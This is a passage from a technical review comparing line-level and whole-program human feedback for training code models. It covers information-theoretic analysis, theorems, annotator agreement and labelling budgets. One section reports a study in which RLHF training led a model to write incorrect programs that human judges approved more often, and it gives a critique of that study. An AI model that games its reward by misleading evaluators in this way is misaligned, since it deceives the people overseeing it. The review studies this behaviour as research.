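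If a dense reward gives +1 for every correct line, the total grows with each harmless line added, without the division by length that limits the gain in c/k. Giving 0 for a correct line and −1 for a wrong one removes the incentive to add such lines, but then a function that does nothing can score as high as a perfect one, so the trainer still needs a reward for passing the tests. Under the prefix convention, a trainer who wants to penalise only the line that caused the failure should apply the penalty only at the first wrong line.

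## What theory says line labels add to a pass or fail verdict

Information theory measures in bits how much more a full set of line labels tells a trainer than a single verdict does. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer has probability p, the question carries

h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits, which falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain.

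### The information in 20 labels and in one verdict

If each line of a 20-line program has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, one line label carries h(0.05) = 0.286 bits, where h is binary entropy, and 20 labels carry 5.7 bits. If the program passes only when every line is correct, it passes with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, so the verdict carries h(0.36) = 0.94 bits.

A trainer who already has the verdict gains the other 4.8 bits from the labels. These bits all come from failing programs, since in this model a pass implies that every line is correct. The labels add an average of 7.5 bits per failing program. A trainer with good tests should therefore have annotators label the programs that fail.

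Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose that every judgement, of a line or of a whole program, is right 80% of the time. An annotator then flags a given line as wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. Part of the variation in the marks is only the annotator's own error, which accounts for h(0.2) = 0.722 bits per mark, and subtracting it leaves the information about the line:

h(0.23) − h(0.2) = 0.778 − 0.722 = 0.056 bits

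Twenty lines give 1.1 bits. The verdict is now "pass" 41.5% of the time, so the same calculation for it gives h(0.415) − h(0.2) = 0.26 bits.

| | Error-free judgements | Judgements 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 line labels, about the lines | 5.7 bits | 1.1 bits |
| One verdict, about the program | 0.94 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 20 line labels, about whether the program passes | 0.94 bits | 0.04 bits |

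As the last row shows, with errors at this rate, the marks on all 20 lines together give much less information about whether the program works than one equally fallible verdict does, because so many flags are false. An average program has 19 correct lines and one wrong one, so the annotator raises an average of 3.8 false flags and 0.8 true ones. Only about 1% of flawless programs get no flags. Marking only failing programs helps a little, but three in four flags are still false. Across all programs, passing and failing, an annotator has to be right about more than 95% of lines before a flag is more likely to be true than false.

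The calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice, including the dependence between lines. Prefix labels, for example, reveal only where the first error is. If each line has a 5% chance of being the first fatal one, perfectly accurate labels carry 3.7 bits instead of 5.7. Faults that span several lines similarly reduce the information in labels under the repair convention.

Lines also differ in difficulty. Suppose an annotator is always right about 16 routine lines and guesses on four hard ones. The annotator will average 90% accuracy, but if only the hard lines contain errors, the marks give no information about which hard lines are wrong.

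People may judge whole programs more accurately than single lines, particularly if they can run them. A verdict that is right 95% of the time carries 0.67 bits, and 20 line labels at 80% accuracy together carry only 1.7 times as much. If the 20 labels take more than 1.7 times as long as the verdict, verdicts supply more bits per hour. This break-even ratio rises to 4.4 if verdicts are also 80% accurate.

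The line labels don't always determine the verdict, as the programs with missing code showed, and in those cases the verdict adds information. Similarly, of 50 solutions to school math problems that Emadi scored with a crude automatic check, six had a wrong final answer even though every step was rated correct.

### Credit assignment

Even an accurate verdict is a poor guide to which lines a trainer should make more likely. In the 20-line example, a fail raises the probability that a given line is wrong from 5% to only 7.8%. An algorithm that receives one reward for the whole program pushes the probabilities of all the lines in the same direction, including those that had nothing to do with the failure.

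Over many programs these pushes can average out. A good line appears in more passing programs than a bad one, so the algorithm in effect compares programs that contain the line with programs that don't. The other lines add noise to this comparison, and longer programs add more. Suppose line 1 has a right version and a fatal version, and every other line is right 95% of the time. In a 20-line program, the right version leads to a pass 38% of the time, so ten attempts with it will almost certainly include a pass. In a 100-line program, it leads to a pass 0.6% of the time, and the trainer needs about 370 attempts with it for a 90% chance of seeing a pass. With an error-free label on line 1, the trainer knows immediately which version is right.

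When every program in a batch fails, the verdicts don't show which lines are wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO, samples several programs for one problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are 0, none differs from the average, so the model doesn't change. PPO may make all the failed programs less likely, but it could treat lines differently only through its predictions of the final outcome, which don't necessarily help. Emadi cites experiments in which predictors trained on final outcomes gave early steps nearly the same value whatever those steps were.

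A graded score breaks the tie among failed programs if their scores differ. The fraction of correct lines usually differs, but so does the proportion of unit tests passed, which doesn't require anyone to check individual lines.

In machine learning, multiple-instance learning means learning about parts from labels on wholes. In its simplest form, a collection passes only if every item in it is good. If A and B fail together and A and C pass together, B must be bad. This inference requires items to recur in different combinations. If A and B always appear together, a learner can't determine which is at fault, however many verdicts it has. Lines of code do recur, but their correctness depends on the surrounding code. The line `a = b` appears in both the faulty `hcf` and the corrected version that reorders the lines. A learner therefore has to treat a line and its context as a single item, and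 such items recur much less often.

### When totals are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision can be nearly as good as process supervision. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each H steps long. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action and earns a reward between 0 and 1. The learner is given the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

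The method is simple. The learner looks for a reward function whose values, added up over each attempt, come closest to the recorded totals in the least-squares sense. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of attempts, and passes these to any algorithm designed for process supervision. Let J(π) be the expected true total for a policy π (a way of choosing actions), and Ĵ(π) the total that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least 1 − δ,

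|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ hides a constant.

The theorem depends on C(π), which measures coverage. Each combination of state and action has a ratio: the probability that π reaches it divided by the probability that the data-generating policy did. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If C(π) is 2, π reaches no combination more than twice as often as the data-generating policy did.

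Jia and colleagues show why errors in the fitted rewards for single steps can cancel only to a limited extent in the old data. If they could cancel freely, coverage of single steps would not be enough. The rewards could be too high for one step and too low for another, and the totals would be right on the old data but wrong for a policy that takes only one of the two steps. Suppose several routes lead into a state and several lead out. If the errors on the way in were +1 on some routes and −1 on others, with opposite errors on the way out, some attempts would combine +1 with +1 and their totals would be off by 2. The data would contain such combinations as long as the old policy visited the state often.

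"Nearly as good" allows for polynomial factors in H. Under this bound, keeping the error constant requires data proportional to H³, so doubling the length of the programs requires eight times as many of them. The amount of data actually needed may be smaller, and Jia and colleagues leave removing these factors to later work. They also extend the result to rankings of two attempts, but that bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible totals.

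The theorem compares outcome and process feedback only where the step rewards add up to the outcome, which is narrower than those terms suggest. A pass or fail verdict meets this condition only trivially, with a reward of 0 on every line except the last. Human line labels add information that the verdict does not contain, so they are not a breakdown of it. The theorem applies more naturally to Wong and Tan's fractional score. For programs of equal length, that score is the sum of the line labels divided by a constant, and under the prefix convention each label depends only on the text up to that line. With good coverage, a learner who sees only the fraction can therefore make up for the missing line labels with polynomially more data. This gives some support to scoring that discards the positions of the errors.

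### Advantages as line rewards

Jia and colleagues also ask which step rewards a trainer can safely construct from outcomes. They consider two candidates, the Q-function and the advantage. For code, the Q-function is the success rate when some chosen programmer μ completes the program after a given line, and the advantage is the change in success rate that the line causes. They prove that the best policy for the advantage of any μ is also the best for the original outcome. They also construct a case in which training on a Q-function produces a policy that scores at least 1/3 below the best, where total reward ranges from 0 to 1.

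The `hcf` function illustrates the difference. Suppose a model completes the function successfully 60% of the time when it starts from scratch, and that line 3, which is harmless but useless, slightly lowers its chance of success. The last column assumes a perfect programmer, who succeeds whenever success is still possible.

| Line | Success rate after the line (model) | Advantage (model) | Advantage (perfect programmer) |
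|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `def hcf(a, b):` | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: `while b != 0:` | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: `c = a` | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4: `b = a % b` | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5: `a = b` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6: `return a` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's advantages add up to −0.6, the final reward of 0 minus the success rate at the start. The same formula holds for any program, so a policy can raise its total advantage only by passing more often. Success rates don't cancel when summed, so rewarding them directly would give a harmless line inserted after line 2 another 0.6, although it brings the function no closer to passing.

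The perfect programmer's column is the reward scheme from the end of the previous section, which gives a penalty at the first wrong line and nothing elsewhere. The theorem therefore provides a reason to use that scheme beyond convenience. It also explains the problem with giving +1 for every correct line, since under the prefix convention those rewards are the perfect programmer's success rates.

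### How quickly the signal fades

Emadi reaches a much less favourable conclusion about outcomes. He models an attempt as a chain of abstract states, such as "on track" and "off track", and asks how many final outcomes a learner needs to tell whether step t was good or bad. Two hypotheses about that step lead to different distributions over the next state. Emadi measures the difference with the χ²-divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and calls its initial value Δ². Every later step blurs the difference, because good and bad states can lead to the same successors. If at most a fraction η of it survives each step, the final outcome retains at most η^(H−t)·Δ², and telling the hypotheses apart with a total error probability of ε takes at least

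n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

outcomes. The requirement grows exponentially with the distance from the end. Turned round, the formula gives a critical horizon, the furthest distance at which n outcomes could still be enough:

H_crit = ln( n·Δ² / (1 − ε)² ) / ln(1/η)

With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, the horizon is about 110 steps. With η = 0.7, it is 32. More data hardly helps, since doubling the number of outcomes adds only 6.6 steps when η = 0.9. In Emadi's simulations with η = 0.7, a simple classifier's accuracy fell to chance about 23 steps from the end, close to the formula's limit of 26. The formula gives only a necessary condition, so a step inside the horizon may still be hard to judge.

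The prefix convention gives a chain of this kind that is easy to calculate, because a program that becomes incorrect never recovers. If each new line makes a correct beginning incorrect with probability q, the fraction η is 1 − q. With a thousand programs and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 90 lines for q = 5% and about 460 lines for q = 1%. On this rough model, signal decay is not much of an obstacle for short functions written by a competent model, but it becomes one for long programs written by a weak model.

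### What separates the two results

Both theorems can be true because they make different assumptions about coverage. Emadi notes that the coverage ratio in his setting grows exponentially with length, so Jia and colleagues' guarantee does not give a polynomial bound there.

Suppose a program has 20 lines with two options for each. The old model chooses between them by tossing a coin, and a new model always takes the first. If the state is the line number, the new model picks each option on each line at most twice as often as the old one, so C is 2. If the state is the whole text so far, the new model reaches its final state every time and the old one does so once in 2²⁰ attempts, so C is about a million. A language model's state is the whole text, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the recombination that exposed the cancelling errors doesn't occur. Jia and colleagues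 acknowledge that in this case step coverage essentially reduces to coverage of entire attempts.

The example exaggerates the problem for a single round of training. If an update multiplies each line's probability by at most 1.05, the ratio for 20 lines is at most 2.7, though for 100 lines it can reach about 130. PPO's small updates and fresh samples therefore help. But the guarantee covers only data collected in advance, and Jia and colleagues leave open the problem of extending it to fresh sampling. For that online setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for outcome rewards under a coverage condition. It also proves that the gap between outcome and step feedback can be exponential, so the two are not equivalent in general.

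The theorems also cover different tasks. Jia and colleagues study learning a policy that earns a high total reward, whereas Emadi studies judging one particular step. If later steps cancel the effect of an early mistake, the learner can't detect it from outcomes, but the mistake also does little damage. When success rates are in the middle of the range, a million outcomes can reveal a difference of roughly a tenth of a percentage point, and a step that changes success by less than that is hardly worth labelling. In the fatal-line chain, by contrast, an early error destroys every chance of success, and outcomes fail to reveal it only because success is already so rare. Line labels are most useful in that situation, because an early line that makes no visible difference today will matter once the model has learned to write the rest.

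Guo (2026) claims in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that a model learning to judge chains of n steps needs about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. Guo derives this from an upper bound on the error with step labels, d·n·ln(T/n)/T, and a lower bound on the error with outcome labels, d·n·ln(T)/T, where T is the number of examples and d describes the complexity of the model class. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1.5. They don't imply a ratio of 6.7, so the claimed theorem shouldn't count as evidence here. Guo also reports measuring a ratio of 4.8 on a mathematics benchmark, but that experimental result doesn't make the derivation valid.

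### Spacing the checkpoints

If the final outcome gives no usable signal about the early steps, a trainer still doesn't have to label every step. A judgement at an intermediate checkpoint gives the steps before it a fresh signal, so only the longest stretch without a judgement has to fit within the horizon. Emadi proves that equal spacing is best when the signal fades at the same rate everywhere. With m equally spaced checkpoints in an attempt of H steps, the longest stretch is H/(m + 1), rounded up. A 100-step attempt with a horizon of 32 therefore needs three checkpoints, after steps 25, 50 and 75.

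When the signal fades at a varying rate, the best schedule puts each checkpoint as late as the horizon allows, so checkpoints are closer together where the signal fades fastest. Emadi compared schedules on a simulated 20-step chain with three checkpoints. The worst-judged step had an error of 0.41 with equal spacing and between 0.69 and 0.77 with the alternatives. The number of checkpoints still has to grow almost in proportion to the length H, as H/log H, for the amount of data to grow only polynomially.

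In code, a checkpoint is a prefix label on one line. Emadi fixes the checkpoint positions in advance, but a person checking a failed program can choose each position based on the previous label. Since prefix labels never switch back from wrong to correct, the person can find the first wrong line of a 20-line program in at most five judgements by halving the remaining lines each time. This assumes every judgement is right, because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half.

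Emadi's framework also measures the loss from such mistakes. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, the surviving fraction is (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36. Twenty further lines cause the same loss if each has a 5% chance of ruining the program, since 0.95²⁰ is also about 0.36. By this measure, the judge's label on a line is worth no more than an exact test of the program finished 20 lines later. These figures are worst-case limits, and the earlier calculation in bits somewhat favours the label, which gives 0.056 bits about the line against 0.033 for an exact verdict. But tests cost almost nothing to run, so annotators with this accuracy would add little on short programs with good tests.

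### How well the models fit code

Both theorems describe a sequence of steps leading to a single outcome, which fits the process of writing a program better than it fits the program itself. A program's lines need not each run once, in the order they are written. A loop runs the same line many times, a function defined at the top may run last, and a line inside an `if` block affects the result only for inputs that reach it.

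A single verdict can also combine several results, since ten tests give ten results and each test runs only some of the lines. If a test fails after running six lines of the 20-line program, each of those six has a 19% chance of being wrong, compared with 7.8% if we know only that the program failed. Results from other tests that run the same lines narrow the search further. Fault localization relies on this kind of evidence, and a trainer who reduces the test results to one bit discards it. A fair comparison would set line labels against all the information from the tests.

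Tests can also check intermediate steps. A programmer can test each function of a long program separately, or print the intermediate values, as the earlier trace of `hcf` does. These checks need no human labels and reveal a mistake closer to where it occurs, though somebody has to know what the intermediate values should be.

A third possibility is to sample many completions from a given line, as Dai and colleagues do to approximate prefix labels. Emadi argues that repeated sampling soon stops helping, because attempts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is ρ, any number of attempts is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. On school mathematics problems he measured a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth 2.2 independent ones.

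That limit seems too pessimistic for judging one line. Attempts at the same problem succeed or fail together largely because some problems are easier than others. Once the beginning of the program is fixed, completions that a model samples separately give independent results. A shared early error lowers the success rate, which is what the trainer is trying to measure. With 64 completions, the trainer can estimate a success rate near one half with a standard error of 6 percentage points, even if the programs look similar.

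Rare success is a harder problem to solve. If 100 lines remain to be written and each has a 5% chance of a fatal error, a sound beginning leads to a pass in only about 0.6% of completions. Most sets of 64 completions then contain no pass, so a correct line looks wrong. Using a stronger model to write the completions would reduce the problem, because it would make fewer errors of its own. So would using a person who can see that the beginning is sound without finishing the program.

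## Studies of people judging code: agreement, errors and time

The calculations in the previous section assumed annotators who are right 80% of the time. Researchers have measured real people on several related tasks: naming the kind of step a line performs, deciding whether a changed line belongs to a bug fix, and giving a verdict on a whole program. None of these is quite the same as marking lines of generated code as correct or wrong, so the results apply only indirectly. Nobody seems to have published how long it takes to mark a single line.

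### Agreement on lines and on whole programs

Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, compared line-by-line and whole-program labels incidentally, while studying how language models solve school mathematics problems with short Python programs. They sorted the programs into six classes: those that call a library function for the relevant mathematical idea, implement the idea from scratch, use only basic arithmetic, search through all possible answers, mix these approaches incoherently, or return an answer without any working. Agreement between annotators was low when they chose one class for each program, but very high when they marked every line and a simple algorithm derived the class from the marks.

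One of their examples asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one of which is twice the other. The program sets `x = 4` and `y = 8`, calls `math.gcd(x, y)` and returns the result. Annotators mark the first two lines as skipped work, because the model produced 4 and 8 without writing out the calculation, and the third as a library call. Labelling these lines is easy, but choosing a single class for the whole program means deciding whether the library call outweighs the skipped work, and sensible people could disagree about that.

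Two of the authors, both computer scientists, independently marked 50 of the 300 programs in this way. They agreed on 93% of the lines and on the class of all 50 programs. Al-Khalili and colleagues give no figure for the low agreement under the earlier scheme, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The comparison was also uncontrolled, because the team settled on line marks after trying several schemes and had presumably had more practice by then. Even with complete agreement on 50 programs, the true rate of disagreement about a program's class could be up to about 6%.

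A bigger difficulty is that these labels mainly identify the kind of step, not whether it is correct. Correct and incorrect calls to a library function get the same label. Al-Khalili and colleagues remark that it is hard to mistake a library call for a brute-force search. It is much easier to miss the mistake in line 5 of `hcf`, `a = b`, because seeing it requires tracing the loop mentally. Three definitions in the guidelines do mention correctness. Basic arithmetic has to be used "in a way that is correct", a from-scratch implementation is "plausibly correct", and disorganised code is "probably incorrect". But there are no separate agreement figures for these three labels. Two automatic classifiers had trouble recognising disorganised code, finding only 16% and 25% of the programs the annotators had put in that class.

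Deriving a program's label from its lines is also riskier when the label is for correctness. In this study, the annotators differed on 7% of the lines, but the algorithm gave each program the same class from either annotator's labels. A rule that fails a program if any line is wrong can turn a disagreement over one line into a disagreement over the whole program. Suppose two annotators read correct ten-line programs and each wrongly flags 3.5% of the lines, independently of the other. They agree on 93% of the lines, as Al-Khalili and colleagues did, but each passes 70% of the programs and they reach the same verdict on 58%.

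### The lines of real bug fixes

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) organised line labelling on a far larger scale in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a program's files. Developers often mix other changes into a commit that fixes a bug, so researchers who want to know which lines fixed the bug have to separate them from the rest. The final data cover 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits from 28 Java projects.

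Sixty-four people labelled the lines. Each had a computing degree or at least a year's experience with Java, and they ranged from graduate students to full professors. For each line, four of them independently chose one of six labels: part of the bug fix, refactoring, unrelated improvement, documentation, whitespace or test. Herbold and colleagues accepted a label if at least three of the four chose it.

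| Outcome | All changed lines | Production code | Tests and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: part of the bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% | 0.3% |
| Consensus: another label | 60.0% | 33.4% | 92.7% |
| No consensus, no vote for bug fix | 6.0% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| No consensus, some votes for bug fix | 8.9% | 14.3% | 1.4% |

Annotators agreed most often when a file's location indicated how to label it. They could label a whole test file with one click, and they disagreed about whether a line belonged to the fix for only 1.4% of the lines in test files. The rate was ten times as high in production code, the part of a project that its users run.

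Careless mistakes explain only a minority of these disputes. Where three people agreed and the fourth didn't, Herbold and colleagues treat the fourth vote as a slip, which gives a slip rate p of 9.0% in production code. If slips are independent, exactly two of four people make one with probability

6p²(1 − p)²

or about 4% of lines. The actual rate was 14.3%, so most of the disputed lines must be hard to classify. People mainly disagreed about whether a change was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

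The missing code discussed in the first section is a recurring problem. Suppose a program crashes because it calls `a.foo()` when `a` is null. If the developer moves the call into a new block that checks that `a` isn't null, the call's indentation changes and its line appears in the list of changes. If the developer instead adds an early exit above the call, the line stays as it was. Herbold and colleagues leave open whether the fault is the call or the missing check. In the cases they looked at, most participants labelled every changed line as part of the fix, so the labels depended on how the developer had written the fix.

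All these annotators could see the developer's fix. Someone who applies the repair convention to generated code often has to work out a fix first and then, like these annotators, decide which of its changes matter. The dispute rate may therefore be higher than 14% for that job. However, a minimal fix to a short generated program contains fewer unrelated changes than a commit in a large project, which should make labelling easier.

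Two features of the study could have increased agreement. The labelling tool suggested some labels in advance, and all four people saw the same suggestions, though they didn't always accept them. Of 23,682 lines that the tool had marked as refactoring, 21.6% were part of the fix according to the consensus. Participants also had an incentive to be careful that few annotation projects can offer, since they could become co-authors only if they labelled at least 200 commits and matched the consensus on at least 70% of their lines.

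In a survey of annotators who had labelled at least 200 commits, just over half of the 35 respondents said they had been unsure about 11–20% of the lines, and another fifth said 21–30%. These estimates are close to the figure from Herbold and colleagues, who conclude that roughly 20% of lines were problematic, made up of about 8% slips and 12% lines without consensus. This suggests giving annotators an "unsure" option, since a forced mark on a line they don't understand looks the same in the data as a confident one. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) uses 212 of these lines to test AI classifiers and treats the 42 lines without consensus as a class called "unclear".

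### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who mark nearly every line as correct will agree most of the time even if neither of them reads the code. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement, and P_e is the rate expected if people kept their overall proportions of each label but assigned the labels at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Herbold and colleagues use a version for more than two annotators and report 0.67, which is "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

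Al-Khalili and colleagues don't report kappa. Their annotators had several marks to choose from, so chance agreement was probably modest. The same 93% would be much less impressive for correctness labels. Suppose two annotators each mark 95% of lines as correct. By chance they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the lines, and so

κ = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.26

which the same scale calls only "fair". Both annotators flag 1.5% of the lines, and each flags a further 3.5% alone. When one of them flags a line, the other therefore flags it only 30% of the time. And if one annotator flags 5% of the lines and the other never flags anything, they agree on 95% of the lines with a κ of 0.

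Kappa changes with the proportion of wrong lines even if the annotators' accuracy doesn't. If two independent annotators are each right about 80% of correct lines and 80% of wrong ones, they agree on 68% of the lines whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.36 when half the lines are wrong, but 0.10 when only 5% are. Kappa measured on a balanced set of examples is therefore a poor guide to ordinary programs, where errors are scarce. It would be more informative to report how often the second annotator confirms a flag, together with the rates of missed errors and false flags on programs with known answers.

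### Verdicts on whole programs

For whole programs, there are data on both how often judges agree and how often they are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students to judge programs written by a 7-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards. The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult algorithmic tasks with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

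Wen and colleagues hired 20 students who studied computer science or electronic engineering and knew Python well. Each student judged ten practice programs, and Wen and colleagues kept ten students for the main experiment after removing those who cheated or were too careless. For each program, a student had ten minutes and could write test inputs and run the code. The student then chose one of five levels of confidence that the program was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. An answer given with full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

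Even with this selection and these incentives, the students misjudged 31.3% of the programs. They approved 29.6% of the incorrect ones on problems that the model failed both before and after the further training described below. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. A program that fails only on large numbers or unusual cases can easily pass such tests.

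The students' verdicts also correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the results of the full test suite (0.49). If their errors had been independent, two students' verdicts would have been correlated only because both were correlated with the test results, and the correlation would have been about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The students must have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they tried the same kinds of simple input. Wen and colleagues may not have computed both correlations on exactly the same programs, but that could hardly account for so large a gap. The gap is direct evidence against the voting formula's assumption that errors are independent.

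Wen and colleagues then trained the model with PPO. They didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the students' habits by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After this training the students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the model solved hardly any more problems. The students' error rate rose to 45.7%, and they approved 47.9% of the incorrect programs. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise in errors wasn't due to less effort.

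Part of the difficulty was that the new incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Students had been catching errors by scanning for expressions likely to break on unusual inputs, such as `l[ind+1]`, which can read past the end of a list, but the trained model wrote fewer of these. When students couldn't follow the logic, they relied on their own tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first one.

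Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code behind the experiments and conclude that much of the result may be due to major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

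The criticism concerns the training, so it doesn't affect the 31.3% error rate, which comes from the model before PPO. The later figures, from ten students judging a particular set of programs, still show that people can judge some programs much less accurately than others of similar quality. But they are weak evidence that RLHF normally produces programs that are harder to judge. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests in a further experiment, false approvals rose far less and the students' confidence matched their accuracy better.

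It is unclear whether line labels would have helped these students. Having to mark every line might have made them read code that they otherwise only tested, but they might equally have marked lines "correct" without understanding them. Wen and colleagues collected only verdicts, and suggest studying whether evaluators are harder to mislead when they give finer-grained feedback.

### Expertise, length and running the code

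More expert annotators would presumably make fewer mistakes, but these studies don't show how many fewer. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability. Herbold and colleagues' participants varied widely in experience, and everyone who labelled more than 200 commits matched the consensus on at least 70% of lines. An ordinary computing background was therefore enough for their task, which didn't require anyone to find a bug.

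Length seems to have little effect on agreement about single lines. Herbold and colleagues plotted the size of each commit against the proportion of its lines without consensus and saw no clear pattern. Verdicts derived from line labels do get worse with length, because false flags accumulate. The two annotators who agreed on 58% of verdicts for correct ten-line programs would each pass only 17% of correct 50-line programs. The students' difficulties with tangled code suggest that complexity is a separate problem.

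All of Wen and colleagues' students were allowed to run the programs, so their experiment can't show how much worse they would have done by reading alone. Running the code can be enough to judge a program as a whole. Someone who tries `hcf(12, 8)` and gets 0 knows that the function is wrong, but still has to trace the loop to decide which line to mark. The false approvals show that passing a few tests is weaker evidence of correctness than it feels.

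Tools can make tracing easier. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) describes a tool that lets programmers compare how alternative patches behave while running, and claims that it cuts debugging time by a third. The user study covered only four bugs, sampled from 31 for which an automatic repair program had produced several plausible patches. Choosing among patches also differs from labelling lines, though both depend on seeing where values go wrong.

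### How long judgements take

The students took nine minutes to judge a program, close to the limit of ten, so some would probably have used more time with a higher limit. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best figure for a different kind of judgement, which is whether an explanation of a bug fix is correct. Two annotators independently judged each of 1,756 explanations that language models had written to accompany bug fixes. The web application they used recorded an average of 182.62 seconds per label, or 178.15 hours in total. That total covers exactly two labels per explanation, so it excludes the discussions with a third person that followed when the annotators disagreed or one was unsure.

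This task resembles line labelling because a typical explanation identifies the faulty part of the program and describes how to repair it, so an annotator has to check a claim about location. In one case, an explanation placed the fault in a return statement that returned the current segment of some text, but the actual fault was that the program never checked whether the segment was null. The accompanying patch passed all the available tests but was still wrong.

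The annotators had three to five years' experience in programming and program repair, and they agreed with a κ of 0.78. They found 69.3% of the explanations incorrect. If both annotators used the two labels in those proportions, this κ corresponds to raw agreement of about 91%. The comparison with line labels is limited because, as noted above, errors were common here but are rare in a typical program.

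They also took only a third as long as the students, probably because they had the developer's patch, the bug report and the failed tests, while the students had only the problem and the program. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the time difference can't be attributed entirely to the patch. Still, it suggests that an annotation project can save a good deal of time by supplying a known correct solution. But annotators may then mark every departure from that solution as wrong, even where the program follows a different valid plan.

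### A budget comparison

Most of this time must go on understanding the program, because choosing one of a few buttons takes seconds. It is therefore useful to write the time for labelling a program of L lines as

t = F + m·L

where F is the fixed time for understanding the program and m is the extra time for each mark. A verdict costs roughly F. The measured times give an idea of F, but m has to be assumed.

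Suppose a project has the same 178.15 hours to collect feedback on 20-line programs, with one annotator per program. The table shows how many programs it can cover for three assumed values of m. The first column uses F from Wen and colleagues' students. The second uses F from Nguyen Tung and colleagues' annotators, and further assumes that judging a short program with a reference solution takes as long as judging an explanation with a developer's patch.

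| Feedback on each 20-line program | F = 540 seconds | F = 183 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1,190 programs | 3,510 programs |
| 20 line labels, 5 seconds each | 1,000 programs | 2,270 programs |
| 20 line labels, 10 seconds each | 870 programs | 1,680 programs |
| 20 line labels, 30 seconds each | 560 programs | 820 programs |

When a program is hard to understand, labeling its lines adds relatively little to the time needed to judge it. At ten seconds a mark, line labels reduce the number of programs that can be judged from 1,190 to 870. Anything that makes understanding quicker, such as a reference solution, increases the share of time spent on labeling, because the annotator still has to mark every line.

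The project gets about 17,300 line labels from 870 programs. If 5% of the lines are wrong, as in the earlier calculations, there are about 870 errors to find. A cautious annotator who catches 40% of them and flags 1% of correct lines would find about 350 errors and raise 165 false flags. An annotator who is right 80% of the time on every line would find twice as many errors, but most of their flags would be false, as the previous section showed. If the project instead collected verdicts on whole programs, it would get 1,190, of which about 370 would be wrong at the students' error rate.

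In the previous section, line labels broke even with verdicts when they took 4.4 times as long, if both were 80% accurate, or 1.7 times as long if verdicts were 95% accurate. Every line-label option in the table takes less than 4.4 times as long as a verdict, but three of the six take more than 1.7 times as long. The students' verdicts were right only 69% of the time, so the 1.7 threshold seems too strict for people like them. That threshold is relevant to projects with good unit tests, but the tests provide accurate verdicts without using any of the 178 hours. The 80% accuracy for lines is still an assumption, and people who misjudge almost a third of whole programs may well not reach it on the lines that contain errors.

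The simple formula probably overstates the value of line labels as well. Someone giving a verdict can stop at the first failed test, but someone labelling lines has to find the cause and then check the rest of the program. Part of the extra time is therefore spent understanding the program further, which F doesn't include.

A project could avoid most of the marking by asking only for the first wrong line, which determines every other label under the prefix convention. If marking that line takes ten seconds and finding it takes no longer than reaching a verdict, the 178 hours cover about 1,170 programs in the first column, almost as many as with verdicts alone. Even if finding the line adds two minutes per program, the same hours cover about 960. Having three people judge each program, so that their votes can be combined, divides all of these program counts by three.

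## Training experiments with human feedback on code

Wong and Tan appear to have run the only published experiment that trains a code generator on line labels made by people. The gains were small, and the experiment had no comparison group of models trained on whole-output ratings. Other researchers have trained models on written explanations and repairs. These contain information that line labels lack, but they take much longer to produce.

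### Ten students and 17 models

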